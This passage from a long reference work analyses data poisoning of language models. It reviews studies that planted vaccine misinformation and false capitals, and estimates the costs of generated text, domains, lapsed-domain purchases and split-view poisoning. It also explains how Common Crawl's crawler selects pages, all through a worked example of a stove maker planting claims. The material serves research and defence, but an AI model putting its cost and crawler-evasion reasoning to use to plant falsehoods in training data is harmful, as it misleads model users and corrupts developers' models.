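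The team first replaced 0.5% or 1% of the training text with false medical articles written by GPT-3.5, then looked for the smallest amount that still had an effect. The best-known result, which Tangermann quotes from the paper in *If Even 0.001 Percent of an AI's Training Data Is Misinformation*, comes from a separate test on vaccines. The researchers replaced 1 million of 100 billion training tokens (0.001%) with 2,000 articles of vaccine misinformation, and harmful content rose by 4.8%. They measured harm by reading passages that the models wrote after short openings, such as "side effects of" followed by the name of a vaccine.

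This is a shift in how often the model wrote harmful passages, which rose somewhat, but the experiment did not show that its normal answer to any question had changed. TechSpot reports that over 7% of answers contained errors at the 0.001% dose, so roughly nine in ten contained none. Tangermann's headline that the whole model "becomes compromised" goes well beyond these results.

The altered models also scored as well as clean ones on standard medical tests. Alber and colleagues rightly present this as a warning that such tests miss the damage. The same scores would also be expected if the probabilities of the models' answers had shifted without changing their top answers, because a model loses marks on a multiple-choice exam only if its top answer changes.

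If The Pile mentions vaccines about as often as the average topic on the list, the 2,000 articles came to less than 1% of the existing mentions. They still had a measurable effect, which is good evidence that changing a model's answer doesn't require matching the number of mentions already there.

Some widely repeated cost claims also come from this study. Alber and colleagues put the price of the 2,000 articles at US$5. According to the supplement to *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, generating 50,000 articles averaging 600 tokens each cost less than $100. The team also estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and also cost under $100.

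The Llama 2 estimate keeps planted text at 0.001% of the training set, so it assumes that the effect depends on the planted text's share of the data. If the effect depends on the amount of planted text instead, 2,000 articles would be enough. In either case, the cost covers only generating the text. The researchers put their articles straight into the training data, so in the cost equation their fixed costs F were zero and their inclusion rate p was 100%.

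### Overwriting a settled fact

Churina and colleagues provide the most useful measurements of flips because they varied the ratio of false to true statements about the same facts. Few answers flipped when 10% of the statements were false, and more than half flipped when 90% were. With equal numbers of true and false statements, the models gave the false answer in 27% to 33% of cases. The highest rate at any ratio was about 64%, in the largest model. The detailed results support the abstract's figure of "over 55%" only when at least 90% of the statements were false, although the abstract applies it to the whole range from 50% to 100%.

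Equal numbers of true and false mentions did not produce a tie, probably because the models had learned the true answers in their original pretraining. But Churina and colleagues found that concrete, common facts moved more than specialised ones, the opposite of what we would expect if earlier mentions protect a fact. This may be partly because a fact with a large initial margin has more margin to lose.

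Tian and Rizoiu (2026), in *Misinformation Without Triggers*, tested capital cities, which are about as settled as any facts. They trained eight existing models, with 0.5 to 48 billion parameters, on statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin". After 1,000 false statements per country, the models gave the false capital a higher probability than the true one in 95.8% to 100% of direct tests.

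With 500 statements, each of the two smallest models still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. In the smaller model's 15 cases, the average margin had shrunk from 18.4 to 0.15 natural logarithms per token, so the planted text had almost changed the answers.

Even a complete flip on direct questions had a limited effect on the model's answers to indirect ones. Tian and Rizoiu built a game in which a fixed rule picks a country's capital from eight cities, using the model's answers to questions such as whether the capital is one of four named cities. After the model was trained on 1,000 false statements, the rule picked the false capital only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than after the same training with true statements. Similarly, a model that names the Tarnwick 3 as the best stove might still leave it out when a hiker asks for a packing list.

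The same researchers trained a model on real Facebook posts about Australia's 2019–20 bushfires. The posts claimed that police had arrested more than 180 arsonists in New South Wales, but police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. A hundred passages in a training run of 256,000 tokens were enough to make the model assert arson arrests in 15 of 36 answers, compared with 1 of 36 after training on neutral text. Only seven of those 15 answers gave the posts' figure of 183, so the model seems to have learned the claim about arrests more reliably than the number.

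### What continued training can show

These experiments on flips all used continued training, in which researchers train an existing model on more text. A thousand false statements must be very few compared with the pages in a model's original training data that name the capital of France, so they would have had almost no effect if only the total mattered. New text evidently has more effect when it is concentrated on a few facts and no true statements about them follow.

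Tian and Rizoiu tried to repair some of the altered models with 2,048 more training steps on text that left out the affected countries. The false answers did not fade, and in one set of runs they rose from 121 to 146 out of 165. Training on true statements about the same countries restored the direct answers. These results also suggest that a false claim competes mainly with other text about the same fact, and hardly at all with the rest of the training set.

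In pretraining from scratch, true pages about France would arrive throughout, mixed with the planted ones, and each would pull the answer back toward the truth. Continued training can show that a model can prefer a false answer to a settled question, and how the ratio of false to true pages matters when they arrive together, but not how many planted pages would produce the same flip in pretraining. Developers do update existing models with newly collected text, which might give a planted claim some of the same advantage, but that text would also contain plenty of ordinary pages about France.

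### Claims that are hard to believe

A claim can be harder to plant because of the amount of existing text, but also because it conflicts with what the model has learned about other subjects. Slocum and colleagues tested 24 false claims of varying plausibility. Besides the recent events, they tested false claims about older news that the models already knew, and technical falsehoods, such as that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane from the air. The least plausible claims, such as that gravity follows an inverse cube law, contradicted basic knowledge.

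For each claim, Slocum and colleagues trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama model on up to 40,000 generated documents of about 500 tokens each, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. The model usually began to answer in line with the claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, or 1 to 5 million tokens. By 10,000 documents, it mostly agreed with the more plausible claims when asked directly, while its agreement with the least plausible ones still increased with more text.

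The least plausible claims also remained fragile. A model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but could identify the error when researchers asked what was wrong with a text that stated the law.

Success depended heavily on the probability the original model assigned to the false answer. On most of the tests, this probability explained nearly 60% of the variation between claims. It may predict the amount of text needed better than a count of existing pages does. The two usually go together, since a model tends to assign a low probability to an answer that few pages support. But a model can also assign a low probability to a claim that no page denies. For example, what it has learned about metal and gas canisters makes it improbable that a stove weighs nine grams.

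Documents that cited well-known people and institutions worked no better than documents that cited none. If that also holds in pretraining, counting pages is a reasonable way to measure planted text, even when some pages seem more authoritative than others.

### Two candidate rules

The evidence suggests one rule for shifts and another for flips:

planted pages for a shift ≈ a constant

planted pages for a flip ≈ k × m

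Here m is the number of pages in the training set that support the existing answer, and k is the number of planted pages needed to outweigh each one.

Both rules follow from a simplified picture of training. A model that matched its training text perfectly would give each answer a probability equal to its share of that text. With n planted pages and m existing ones, the odds of the planted answer against the existing one would be n / m. Going from 10 planted pages to 100 multiplies those odds by ten, whatever m is, but the planted answer becomes the more likely one only when n exceeds m. On a subject with 200,000 existing pages, that tenfold gain would raise the planted answer's probability from about 0.005% to 0.05%, which no user would notice.

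The rule for shifts has fair support in base models. The experiments on pairs of famous brands, Zhang and colleagues' comparisons and the vaccine test all found that a few hundred thousand to a million planted tokens per claim had an effect, though the subjects must differ widely in how much text already exists about them. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because Zhang's team and Alber's both used about 100 billion training tokens and doses that work out to 0.001% per claim or subject. Nobody has planted the same amount of text on an obscure subject and a heavily covered one and compared the results.

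The rule for flips has weaker support. The ratios from Churina and colleagues would put k between 1 and 9, since the false answer did not become the usual one when false and true statements were equal in number, but did at nine to one. Slocum and colleagues also cite earlier work in which models settled conflicts between claims by how often each appeared. Two results count against the rule. Answers about common facts shifted more than answers about specialised ones, and 1,000 statements were enough to change answers about capitals. Apart from the earlier work, all of this evidence comes from continued training, so the rule remains a guess about pretraining from scratch.

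A flip also requires at least as many pages as a model needs to learn the claim at all. The table uses the 525 pages estimated for a shift as that minimum and shows the larger of the two numbers. The first three page counts are made up for illustration. The last is the average number of mentions per medical topic in The Pile, which overstates how many pages support any one fact.

| Target | Pages supporting another answer | Planted pages for a flip |
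|---|---|---|
| Weight of a new stove | 0 | 525 |
| Reputation of a little-known firm | 40 | 525 |
| Choice between two famous brands | 5,000 | 5,000 to 45,000 |
| Settled medical fact | 233,000 | 233,000 to 2.1 million |

On these assumptions, existing text starts to increase the amount needed once there are about 60 to 525 competing pages, which is roughly where a data void ends. All the numbers refer to pages that reach the training set and to the answers of a base model, before post-training.

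Existing pages compete with planted text only if they argue for a different answer. Many pages mention Boeing and Airbus, but far fewer argue that one is better than the other, which may be why the brand experiments could shift that preference with so little text. The hiker's question is also easier to influence if the existing recommendations are divided. If 3,000 pages recommend a stove for high wind but are split among dozens of models, the Tarnwick 3 has to outweigh only the most popular one. With 400 pages recommending that rival, the rule gives 525 to 3,600 planted pages, compared with 3,000 to 27,000 if all the recommendations were for the same stove.

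## The price of text and of a place to publish it

For a claim about the Tarnwick 3 itself, the manufacturer needs roughly 525 pages in the training set. At the illustrative rate used earlier, 1% of published pages enter the training set, so it has to publish 52,500. Language models can write those pages so cheaply that writing them adds little to the total cost. Most of the money goes on places to publish them, which range from a new domain name at about eleven dollars a year to a respected site at whatever price its owner will accept.

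### A thirtieth of a cent per article

Companies that sell access to language models charge by the token, at one rate for the text a customer sends in (input) and a higher one for the text the model writes (output). In September 2026, OpenAI charged $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Luna, its cheapest GPT-6 model. An article of 600 tokens, or about 450 words, then costs

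600 × $0.50 / 1,000,000 = $0.0003

A 400-token set of instructions adds $0.00004 to the cost. Alber and colleagues paid up to $0.002 for each of their GPT-3.5 articles, which had the same average length. The price is now about a sixth of that, and the newer model writes better.

In August 2026, Google charged slightly less for its older Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The table uses both companies' list prices. The last two columns are this reference's own calculations and leave out the instructions.

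| Model | Output price per million tokens | One 600-token article | One million articles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, delayed processing | $0.25 | $0.00015 | $150 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | $0.40 | $0.00024 | $240 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.50 | $0.0003 | $300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | $2.50 | $0.0015 | $1,500 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $10.00 | $0.006 | $6,000 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $50.00 | $0.03 | $30,000 |

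These figures are for a model that writes only the article. Many current models reason at length first, and Google bills those "thinking tokens" as output. If a model reasons for 1,200 tokens before writing a 600-token article, the price triples.

The price of cheap text has moved in both directions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Luna* lists an input price of $0.20 for the previous version, twice the current rate. Google's Flash-Lite models rose from $0.40 per million output tokens for version 2.5 to $1.50 for 3.1 and $2.50 for 3.5. The increase makes little difference to the stove maker as long as Google keeps selling version 2.5, since a page about a camping stove doesn't need the latest model.

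The Tarnwick pages are a little longer, at 800 tokens each, so GPT-6 Luna would write each for $0.0004 and all 52,500 for $21. The highest estimate so far, for changing the answer on a settled medical fact, was 2.1 million pages in the training set, which would cost $840 to write. The text becomes expensive only after allowing for a 1% inclusion rate, which requires a hundred times as many pages and raises the cost to about $84,000.

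### What the token price leaves out

If a buyer sends a model the same instructions 52,500 times, many of the articles will be near-copies, and deduplication may remove them. To get different articles, the buyer has to vary the instructions and background material. A new 2,000-token brief for each page adds $0.0002, or half the price of writing the page, which is still very little. Finding enough to say about one stove is harder, but the limit may be quite high, since Slocum and colleagues trained a model on up to 40,000 generated documents about a single false claim.

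Having a person check the pages would cost roughly two thousand times as much as writing them. Reading a 600-word page takes about two and a half minutes, so at an assumed wage of $20 an hour, each page would cost $0.83 to check, and all 52,500 would cost about $44,000. Checking only one page in 50 would reduce that to $875.

Automatic checking is cheaper, but it still costs more than writing. OpenAI charges $10 per 1,000 web searches, plus the tokens the model reads in the results, so a single search costs 25 times as much as a Tarnwick page. Google charges $14 per 1,000 searches for its Gemini 3 models after a free monthly allowance. A search is also little help with a new product like the stove, because the manufacturer is the only source for its weight.

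Even a buyer who is happy to spread falsehoods has to check that the pages agree with each other. If a third of them give the Tarnwick 3's weight as 90 grams and the rest give other figures, the manufacturer has paid for pages that work against each other.

Translating a page costs about as much as writing a new one. GPT-6 Luna would read the page's 800 tokens and write roughly 800 more, at a total cost of $0.00048, so translating all 52,500 pages into 11 other languages would cost about $280. Some languages need more tokens for the same content, which raises the cost a little. The manufacturer would also need people who can read those languages and somewhere to publish twelve times as many pages.

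### A new domain

A new website needs a domain name, such as example.com, which the owner rents by the year. The wholesale price of a .com name rose from $10.26 to $10.97 on 1 November 2026, according to Verisign (2026), which runs the .com registry. Registrars, which sell names to the public, also pay $0.20 per name to ICANN, the body that coordinates domain names. This brings their cost to $11.17 (*.com Wholesale Price Rises to $11.17 on November 1, 2026*, 2026), and they add a markup. The trade news site webhosting.today (2026) estimates that the wholesale price will reach about $13.45 by 2029 if Verisign takes every increase its contract allows.

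One domain name costs little, but putting every page on one host is risky. The manufacturer would need about 990 hosts for its 52,500 pages at 53 pages per host, the average in Common Crawl's August 2026 snapshot. Registering a separate .com name for each host would cost at least $11,000 a year, over 500 times as much as the text (this reference's own arithmetic). The manufacturer could probably pay less, because the owner of one name can run several hosts under it, but a filter that blocks whole domains would then remove all the hosts under that name.

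Storage is a small part of the cost. Pages in the August snapshot average about 44 kilobytes compressed, so 52,500 of them would take up 2.3 gigabytes, and plain pages of prose need much less. Running 990 separate sites takes more work, because someone has to set them up, renew the domain names and notice when one breaks. That labour belongs in the fixed cost F.

Including registration, each Tarnwick page costs about $0.21, and the text accounts for less than 0.2% of that. If the manufacturer used GPT-6 Astra instead of Luna, the text would be about a sixth of the cost. The better writing would be worth paying for if it got noticeably more pages through the quality filters.

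### The $60 dataset

Much lower prices circulate in discussions of data poisoning. The best known comes from Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*. For $60, they calculated, someone could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two large collections of captioned images used to train image models. The method, which they call split-view poisoning, depends on how maintainers distribute such collections:

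1. A maintainer crawls the web and publishes a list of image addresses, each with the caption found beside the image. The images themselves stay on other people's websites.
2. Some of those people stop paying for their domain names. The names lapse and go back on sale.
3. A buyer registers a lapsed name and from then on decides what every address under it returns.
4. Later, a researcher downloads the dataset by visiting each address on the list. At the lapsed name, the researcher receives whatever the buyer has put there, paired with the original caption.

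The maintainer and the researcher have then seen different content at the same address. The buyer doesn't need to know when the researcher will download the images, because anyone who downloads them while the buyer owns the domain name gets the buyer's images.

When Carlini and colleagues checked in 2022, 0.71% of the images in LAION-400M and 1.51% of those in COYO-700M were on expired domains. They ranked the domains available to buy by how many of the dataset's images each hosted per dollar, using a registrar's prices from July 2023. Buying enough of the top-ranked domains to control 0.01% of LAION-400M, about 40,000 images, would have cost under $60 a year, or roughly 0.15 cents per image. Domains further down the ranking cost more per image. With $1,000, a buyer could have controlled at least 0.05% of LAION-400M.

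Buying lapsed domain names can work even on a new dataset. On the day COYO-700M came out, a buyer could already have taken over more than 0.1% of its images for under $1,000, because the maintainers had spent nearly a year collecting addresses and some of the domain names had lapsed by then.

To see whether anyone still downloaded these datasets, the team bought six lapsed domains from each of ten datasets and logged the visitors, without serving any images. Over several months, they counted more than 800 downloads that a malicious owner of the domains could have tampered with. In a separate test on their own machines, they replaced 1,000 images in a copy of LAION-400M, or 0.00025% of the dataset, and trained a model on it. The model misclassified the target image 60% of the time.

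They also looked for signs that someone had already carried out the attack, such as domains that had changed hands and now served different images. They found only one in an older collection of 3.3 million images, and its new owner was a speculator who answered every request with an advertisement. They found none in a sample of a few thousand domains from LAION-400M.

### Fingerprints, and what they can't check

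Dataset maintainers can defend against split-view poisoning by publishing a cryptographic hash of each image along with its address. A hash is a short string computed from a file, and any change to the file changes the string. The downloading software recomputes the hash and discards any image that doesn't match. Carlini and colleagues wrote to the maintainers of all ten datasets, and six of the datasets now come with hashes. The team also added the check as an option in the most popular downloading tool.

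Hashes can't distinguish an attack from routine maintenance. Of the 3.3 million images in that older collection, which dates from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million still matched their original hashes. Requiring an exact match would discard the other 1.8 million, about 62% of those still online, though most had presumably changed for ordinary reasons, such as a website resizing its pictures. A looser hash tolerates small changes, but an attacker can craft a harmful image that still matches.

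The check also does nothing unless people run it. Two of the ten datasets had hashes before the study, but for each of them, only one in six popular download scripts verified the hashes. Three large datasets that appeared after the paper's first release came without hashes.

A hash can show that a file hasn't changed since the maintainer first saw it, but not that its contents were true to begin with. If the stove maker publishes its pages before the crawler arrives, a hash would only confirm that the planted text hasn't changed. Carlini and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem for Common Crawl, which has no trusted earlier copy to compare against. One alternative they mention is to accept a claim only if many different websites make it. A buyer would then have to pay for more sites, but the rule would also exclude true facts that only one website has recorded, including the real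 weight of a new stove.

### Why the price doesn't carry over to text

Common Crawl's snapshots contain the pages themselves, so someone who buys a lapsed domain in 2026 can't change what the crawler stored from it in 2024, even if developers later train on that snapshot. The new owner can only publish new pages and hope that a later crawl picks them up, as the stove maker would have to do with any other domain.

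0.01% of the August 2026 snapshot is 214,000 pages. At 53 pages per host, those would take about 4,000 hosts, and registering a .com name for each would cost about $45,000 a year, some 750 times the $60. Even this assumes that the crawler fetches every page. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because one counts images and the other pages, but they show how much the low price depended on using addresses that were already in the dataset.

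The $60 method could still work on a text collection distributed as a list of page addresses, which maintainers sometimes do to save storage or to avoid copyright and privacy problems. Anyone who downloaded the pages from such a list would be exposed in the same way as the image researchers.

### What a lapsed name brings with it

Expired domains may still be worth buying for planted text. Suppose a hiking club folds and lets its domain expire, and the stove maker buys it. Dozens of outdoor sites still link to the domain. A crawler that follows those links, or uses them to choose which sites to visit, may reach the stove maker's new pages there sooner than it would reach pages at an unknown address.

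Lapsed domain names are plentiful. Verisign reports that owners renewed 75.0% of the .com and .net names that came due in the last quarter of 2025, so about one in four lapsed. There were 179.1 million .com and .net names in mid-2026, according to Verisign's *DNIB.com Reports Internet Has 401.6 Million Domain Name Registrations* (2026). If every name came due once a year, around 45 million would lapse annually. The true number is lower because owners can register a name for several years at a time, but it must still be in the tens of millions.

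Most of these names probably never attracted many links. Bidders compete for the ones that did, so only names that nobody else wanted are available for the ordinary registration fee. Carlini and colleagues left names held by speculators out of their calculation because buying one is often slow and expensive. Their $60 figure is therefore not an estimate of what a well-linked hiking domain would cost.

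New pages on an abandoned domain may not benefit from its old links. Criminals do exploit such a domain's remaining reputation. Carlini and colleagues cite earlier research on people who took over the domains of defunct banks, or of sites that supplied code to other websites, to spread malware or steal data. But these schemes work because people and software keep using the old address, so they don't show that a crawler will visit new pages there.

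The team's visitor logs show that software goes on requesting old addresses for years, but they are weak evidence of whether new pages on the same domain would get crawled. The team's lapsed domains received about 15 million requests a month, but 77% of these carried the signature of the image-downloading tool, which was working through lists of old addresses. Even if all the rest came from general crawlers, that would be about 3.5 million requests a month, and the team had chosen half of the domains because they hosted the most images in its dataset. The team had also asked crawlers to stay away.

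Search engines provide indirect evidence. Google's *What web creators should know about our March 2024 core update* (2024) introduced a rule against "expired domain abuse", which means buying a lapsed name mainly to manipulate search rankings with pages of little or no value to users. Google's example is a former medical site that now hosts low-quality casino content. The rule suggests that people were doing this, presumably because it sometimes worked. This evidence covers only search, and only the period before the rule.

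Google says it is fine to use an old domain name for a new, original site that serves people first, so a real hiking magazine on the club's old domain would be acceptable. A few thousand generated pages about the Tarnwick 3 probably wouldn't be, and they could also break a second rule, against "scaled content abuse". That rule covers pages that a person or a machine produces in bulk mainly to influence rankings. Google uses automated systems and, where needed, human reviewers to find violations, and it may rank offending sites lower or remove them from the results.

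Google also says that its main ranking systems work mostly on individual pages, with some signals for whole sites. The old links point to the club's old pages, so a new page might benefit only from the site-wide signals. Sellers often advertise lapsed domain names with an "authority" score from a third-party service. Google says these scores don't correspond to any of its own signals, so a high score may raise a name's price without making it more useful.

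None of these rules binds a training crawler. Common Crawl's next snapshot could include a domain that Google has penalised and omit one that does well in search. A penalty would matter indirectly if fewer people then found the site and linked to it. Existing links to an old domain are therefore a reason to expect a somewhat higher inclusion rate for text planted there, but the evidence doesn't show how much higher.

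### Renting or buying a reputation

The manufacturer could instead pay for space on a site that crawlers already visit, by sponsoring an article in an outdoor magazine or sending out a press release. Its own pages on new domains provide a way to judge the price. If p is the inclusion rate for those pages, c is what each one costs including its share of registration, and q is the inclusion rate for a sponsored page, then

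highest fee worth paying = q × c / p

The table applies this to Tarnwick pages at $0.21 each. It assumes that half of all sponsored pages reach the training set, which is a guess, and it leaves out staff and hosting costs.

| Inclusion rate on the maker's own sites | Cost of each page that gets in | Highest fee worth paying |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.10 | $1.05 |
| 1% | $21 | $10.50 |
| 0.1% | $210 | $105 |
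| 0.01% | $2,100 | $1,050 |

At a 1% inclusion rate, a sponsored article would have to cost less than $10.50 to compete, and few established magazines are likely to sell one for that. At 0.01%, a fee of several hundred dollars would be good value. The buyer therefore needs to estimate the inclusion rate of its own sites before it can judge the price of a sponsored article. The comparison also somewhat undervalues the sponsored article, because the magazine's readers might buy the stove, whereas hardly anyone will read a site that exists only for crawlers.

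A press release may be worth less than the number of outlets carrying it suggests, because distribution services send them all the same text, and the copies may count as a single document after deduplication.

Google's rules also complicate sponsorship. Since May 2024 it has acted against "site reputation abuse", where a site publishes other people's pages with little oversight so that they can benefit from its standing in search. Sponsored pages can fall under this rule, although ordinary advertorials for a publication's regular readers don't. A publisher that sells space for pages that break the rule has to keep them out of Google's results or risk a penalty. A training crawler may still collect a page that is kept out of Google's results, so the page might still do what the stove maker wants. But the risk of a penalty gives careful publishers a reason to refuse such pages or charge more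 for them.

Google's later guidance, *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), says that moving offending pages to another established site may cause the same problem there, while moving them to a new domain with no reputation is far less likely to. A buyer can therefore avoid the rule by using a new domain, but loses the established site's reputation, which it was paying for.

Buying an established site avoids some of this. Google's March 2024 wording concerns third-party pages, so it doesn't cover the new owner's own articles, although the rule against bulk pages still applies. The buyer gets the old pages with their addresses and inbound links, and can add a paragraph about the Tarnwick 3 to articles that crawlers may already revisit. A lapsed domain rarely allows this because its old pages are usually gone.

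The purchase price can also overstate the cost of planting text, because the site may go on earning money. Suppose a hiking site makes $500 a month and its owner wants three years' income for it, or $18,000 (the numbers are invented). If the stove maker runs it as a normal hiking site, it gets its money back in three years and still owns the site. But if it fills the site with Tarnwick pages, readers and advertisers will probably leave, and most of the $18,000 becomes the cost of planting the text.

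## Which pages crawlers fetch

The stove maker can write 52,500 pages for $21 and register 990 domain names for about $11,000 a year, but the pages can't affect a model unless a crawler fetches them. The inclusion rate p therefore combines the chance that a crawler fetches a page with the chance that a fetched page survives filtering and selection. Common Crawl publishes a good deal about how its crawler chooses pages, much more than the companies that make chatbots publish about theirs.

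### A fixed number of pages

Common Crawl has addresses for far more pages than it can fetch. Its database held about 25 billion page addresses in early 2023, according to slides by one of its engineers (Nagel 2023, *Common Crawl*). For each crawl, the software selected about 4 billion of these addresses and fetched about 3 billion. The rest failed for reasons such as dead pages, network errors and sites that refused the crawler.

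Crawls are smaller now. Common Crawl's *November 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) reports 2.20 billion pages from 41.2 million hosts, slightly more of both than in August. If the database is still its 2023 size, one crawl covers less than a tenth of it.

Every planted page starts out as a new address, so the stove maker cares most about how many new addresses each crawl includes. November's crawl had 767.9 million, but the number varies a lot. Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives 479 million, and its *October 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026) gives 830.1 million. A page published just before a crawl like October's presumably has a better chance of being fetched than one published just before a crawl like June's.

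The crawler finds new addresses through links and sitemaps, files in which a site lists its pages. In 2023, Nagel's team took about 4 billion addresses from links in the previous crawl and another 4 billion from 20 million sitemaps. A further 1.5 billion came from a one-day crawl that started at the home pages of 40 million sites. A new site that nobody links to is hard to discover by any of these routes.

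Common Crawl also limits how many pages it takes from each domain. In 2022, the highest-ranked domains could supply up to 35 million addresses each, with at most 150,000 from any one host. A new domain, or one ranked below about 64 millionth, could supply up to 1,000 addresses, with at most 800 from one host and no more than six subdomains. The limits for domains in between followed a logarithmic scale.

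If those limits still apply, they change the estimate of 990 domains, which assumed 53 pages per host. At 1,000 pages each, 53 new domains could hold all 52,500 pages, and registering them would cost about $600 a year (this reference's own arithmetic). But 1,000 is a maximum, and the crawler may fetch far fewer. The limit on subdomains also rules out the cheaper plan of running hundreds of hosts under one name.

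Common Crawl introduced the subdomain limit after its crawler ran into a cluster of spam sites in October 2017. The sites linked to each other, and the crawler fetched 56 million of their pages, 1.5% of the crawl, from 70,000 domains. Links pointed to another 2.5 billion subdomains that the crawler might have tried next. Common Crawl's engineers now also look for low-ranking domains with suspiciously many subdomains or outgoing links. Once they identify a few sites in a cluster, they can use the links between the sites to find the others.

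### Harmonic centrality

The ranking that sets these limits uses harmonic centrality, a measure of how few links it takes to get to a site from the rest of the web. For a site x, it is

H(x) = the sum of 1 / d(y, x) over all other sites y

where d(y, x) is the smallest number of links that lead from y to x. A site with no route to x adds nothing.

Suppose the web has only three sites. A walking club links to a hiking magazine, the magazine links to the Tarnwick site, and there are no other links. The magazine is one link away from Tarnwick and the club is two links away, so Tarnwick scores 1 + 1/2 = 1.5. The magazine scores 1 because only the club links to it, and the club scores 0 because no site links to it. If the magazine dropped its link and the club linked to Tarnwick directly, Tarnwick's score would fall to 1.

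The difference is much larger on the real web. If 100,000 sites link to the magazine and have no shorter route to Tarnwick, the magazine's link adds 1 + 100,000/2 = 50,001 to Tarnwick's score. Links from fifty new sites with no inbound links add 50 in total. Common Crawl (2026) similarly tells marketers that one link from a site at the core of the web could help more than dozens from isolated sites. The stove maker therefore can't raise the score of one new domain much by linking to it from its other new domains.

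Common Crawl calculates the ranking from links on other people's pages, so old links to the defunct hiking club's lapsed domain should keep counting for as long as those pages stay up. The limit applies to the whole domain, so it would cover the stove maker's new pages too. Nobody seems to have measured the effect for lapsed domains, but it is a better reason to buy one than anything in Google's search guidance.

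The crawler chooses pages partly by rank and partly at random, so low-scoring pages have some chance of being fetched. Outsiders can look up which pages Common Crawl has captured, but they can't see why it left others out. Nagel explained on Common Crawl's mailing list, in reply to Stegrell (2023) in the thread *Mixture of questions*, that the database of known addresses is not public. Paris, Celikkanat and Foppiano (2026) write in *Measuring What the Crawler Sees* that the crawler derives each month's list from the previous month's database, so a site's treatment in one crawl affects the next.

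### How many of a site's pages get in

Common Crawl misses many pages, even on established sites. *Data Scout* (Garg, Zahid and colleagues, 2026) describes a crawler built at IBM that looks for text on one subject. For mathematics, a language model wrote 4,816 search queries, and the crawler explored some of the hosts in Google's results. The team then looked up 1,000 of the crawled addresses in Common Crawl's index of all its snapshots.

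Common Crawl had only about 37% of the addresses. It was missing 59.9% even though it had other pages from the same host, and just 3.3% were on hosts it had never captured. For example, it had 2.5 million addresses from Carnegie Mellon University's computer science site, but its crawler doesn't go deep enough on such sites to find many of their specialised pages.

A search consultant writing in Search Engine Journal in August 2026 found a similar share on a much smaller site, where the July crawl included 42 of the 97 pages in the sitemap. One of the consultant's articles appeared in only one of the last 12 crawls, so a single crawl can understate a page's chance of ever being included.

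These two results put the chance of a fetch at around 40% for a page on a site that already has some standing. The IBM figure covers only one subject, across all snapshots, and the other covers only one consultant's website, in a single snapshot. A new domain would probably do worse. But if 40% applied to the stove maker, an overall inclusion rate of 1% would mean that only one in forty fetched pages passed the later stages.

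### The crawler doesn't select for quality

*Host-Aware Web Crawling for LLM Pretraining Data* (Ostendorff, 2026) tests whether ranking by centrality gives Common Crawl better pages. Ostendorff, who works at Common Crawl, took 3 million documents on 532,628 hosts from a crawl in early 2024 and scored each document with ten classifiers. Six predict how useful a page will be for training, and the other four score it for topics such as science or medicine.

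Differences between hosts accounted for 43% to 62% of the variation in page scores, depending on the classifier. Differences between pages on the same host accounted for the rest.

Ostendorff then simulated a crawler that could fetch only 10% of the pages. When it visited hosts in order of centrality, it collected 0.7 to 1.8 times as many high-quality pages as when it visited them at random. A crawler given each host's quality in advance would have collected 4 to 8 times as many. The worst result, 0.7, came from a classifier that gives much higher scores to hosts in languages other than English. Centrality also varies with language, which partly explains the low result.

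Ostendorff also cites Craw4LLM, an earlier simulation that included training models on the pages. Models trained on pages chosen by their number of incoming links reached 69.5% of the best achievable performance, while models trained on randomly chosen pages reached 78.1%.

The real crawler does not favor quality either. Across 5.65 million hosts, Ostendorff compared the share of each host's known addresses that Common Crawl had fetched with the share of its fetched pages that passed a quality filter. The correlation was −0.08, close to zero. Ostendorff estimates that this one crawl left out about 58 million good pages whose addresses Common Crawl already had, many of them on the sites of news publishers and scholarly archives. The estimate assumes that a host's unfetched pages are as good as its fetched ones.

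Common Crawl set out to sample the web broadly, so this is expected. It helps the stove maker, because badly written pages are about as likely to be fetched as good ones. Ostendorff also found that Common Crawl had fetched nearly all the known addresses on most hosts. The crawler may never have learned of many of the IBM team's missing pages, so their absence doesn't contradict that finding. The main difficulty for a small new site is therefore probably getting the crawler to discover its pages.

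### What sampling would do to bulk sites

Ostendorff proposes that a crawler fetch three pages from each host, score them, and then crawl only the best-scoring hosts in depth. In simulations, this collected up to 7.8 times as many high-quality pages per fetch as crawling every host to the same depth. The advantage shrank to 1.7 times as the crawl budget grew. Setting each host's depth by its centrality, which is close to what Common Crawl does now, barely beat equal depth.

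Such a policy could be expensive for a buyer of cheap bulk text. If each of the stove maker's hosts scored badly and the crawler fetched only its three sample pages, the stove maker would need 17,500 hosts to get 52,500 pages fetched. Registering a .com name for each host would cost about $195,000 a year, roughly 18 times the earlier figure (this reference's own arithmetic).

If the sample scored well, the crawler would fetch the whole host, and the stove maker might need fewer hosts than it does today. The classifiers judge whether text resembles useful training material, not whether the Tarnwick 3 is the best stove in high wind. Having GPT-6 Astra write all 52,500 pages would cost about $2,100, so a buyer might find it cheaper to pay for better writing than for more domains, and the policy would hurt careless spam most.

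All of this is inference, because Ostendorff ran the simulations on pages that Common Crawl had already fetched and included no sites built to plant text. The quality of three pages from a host is also only a rough guide to the quality of its other pages (the correlation was 0.53), so the crawler would sometimes skip good hosts and explore bad ones.

The IBM crawler already works in a similar way. It fetched up to 500 pages from each of 10,000 hosts, then went deeper only on the 1,146 hosts where at least 10% of the pages passed a test for good mathematical content. Its starting points came from Google's results, so a site that Google had demoted for spam would have had little chance of being a candidate. If more developers build crawlers like this, search penalties will also start to affect training data.

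### Propaganda in the archive

In April 2026, the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) searched Common Crawl for text planted by Russian and Chinese influence campaigns, as part of its study *Pravda in the pipeline*. To look for traces of that text in Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large Meta model with no post-training, the researchers gave the model the opening sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest.

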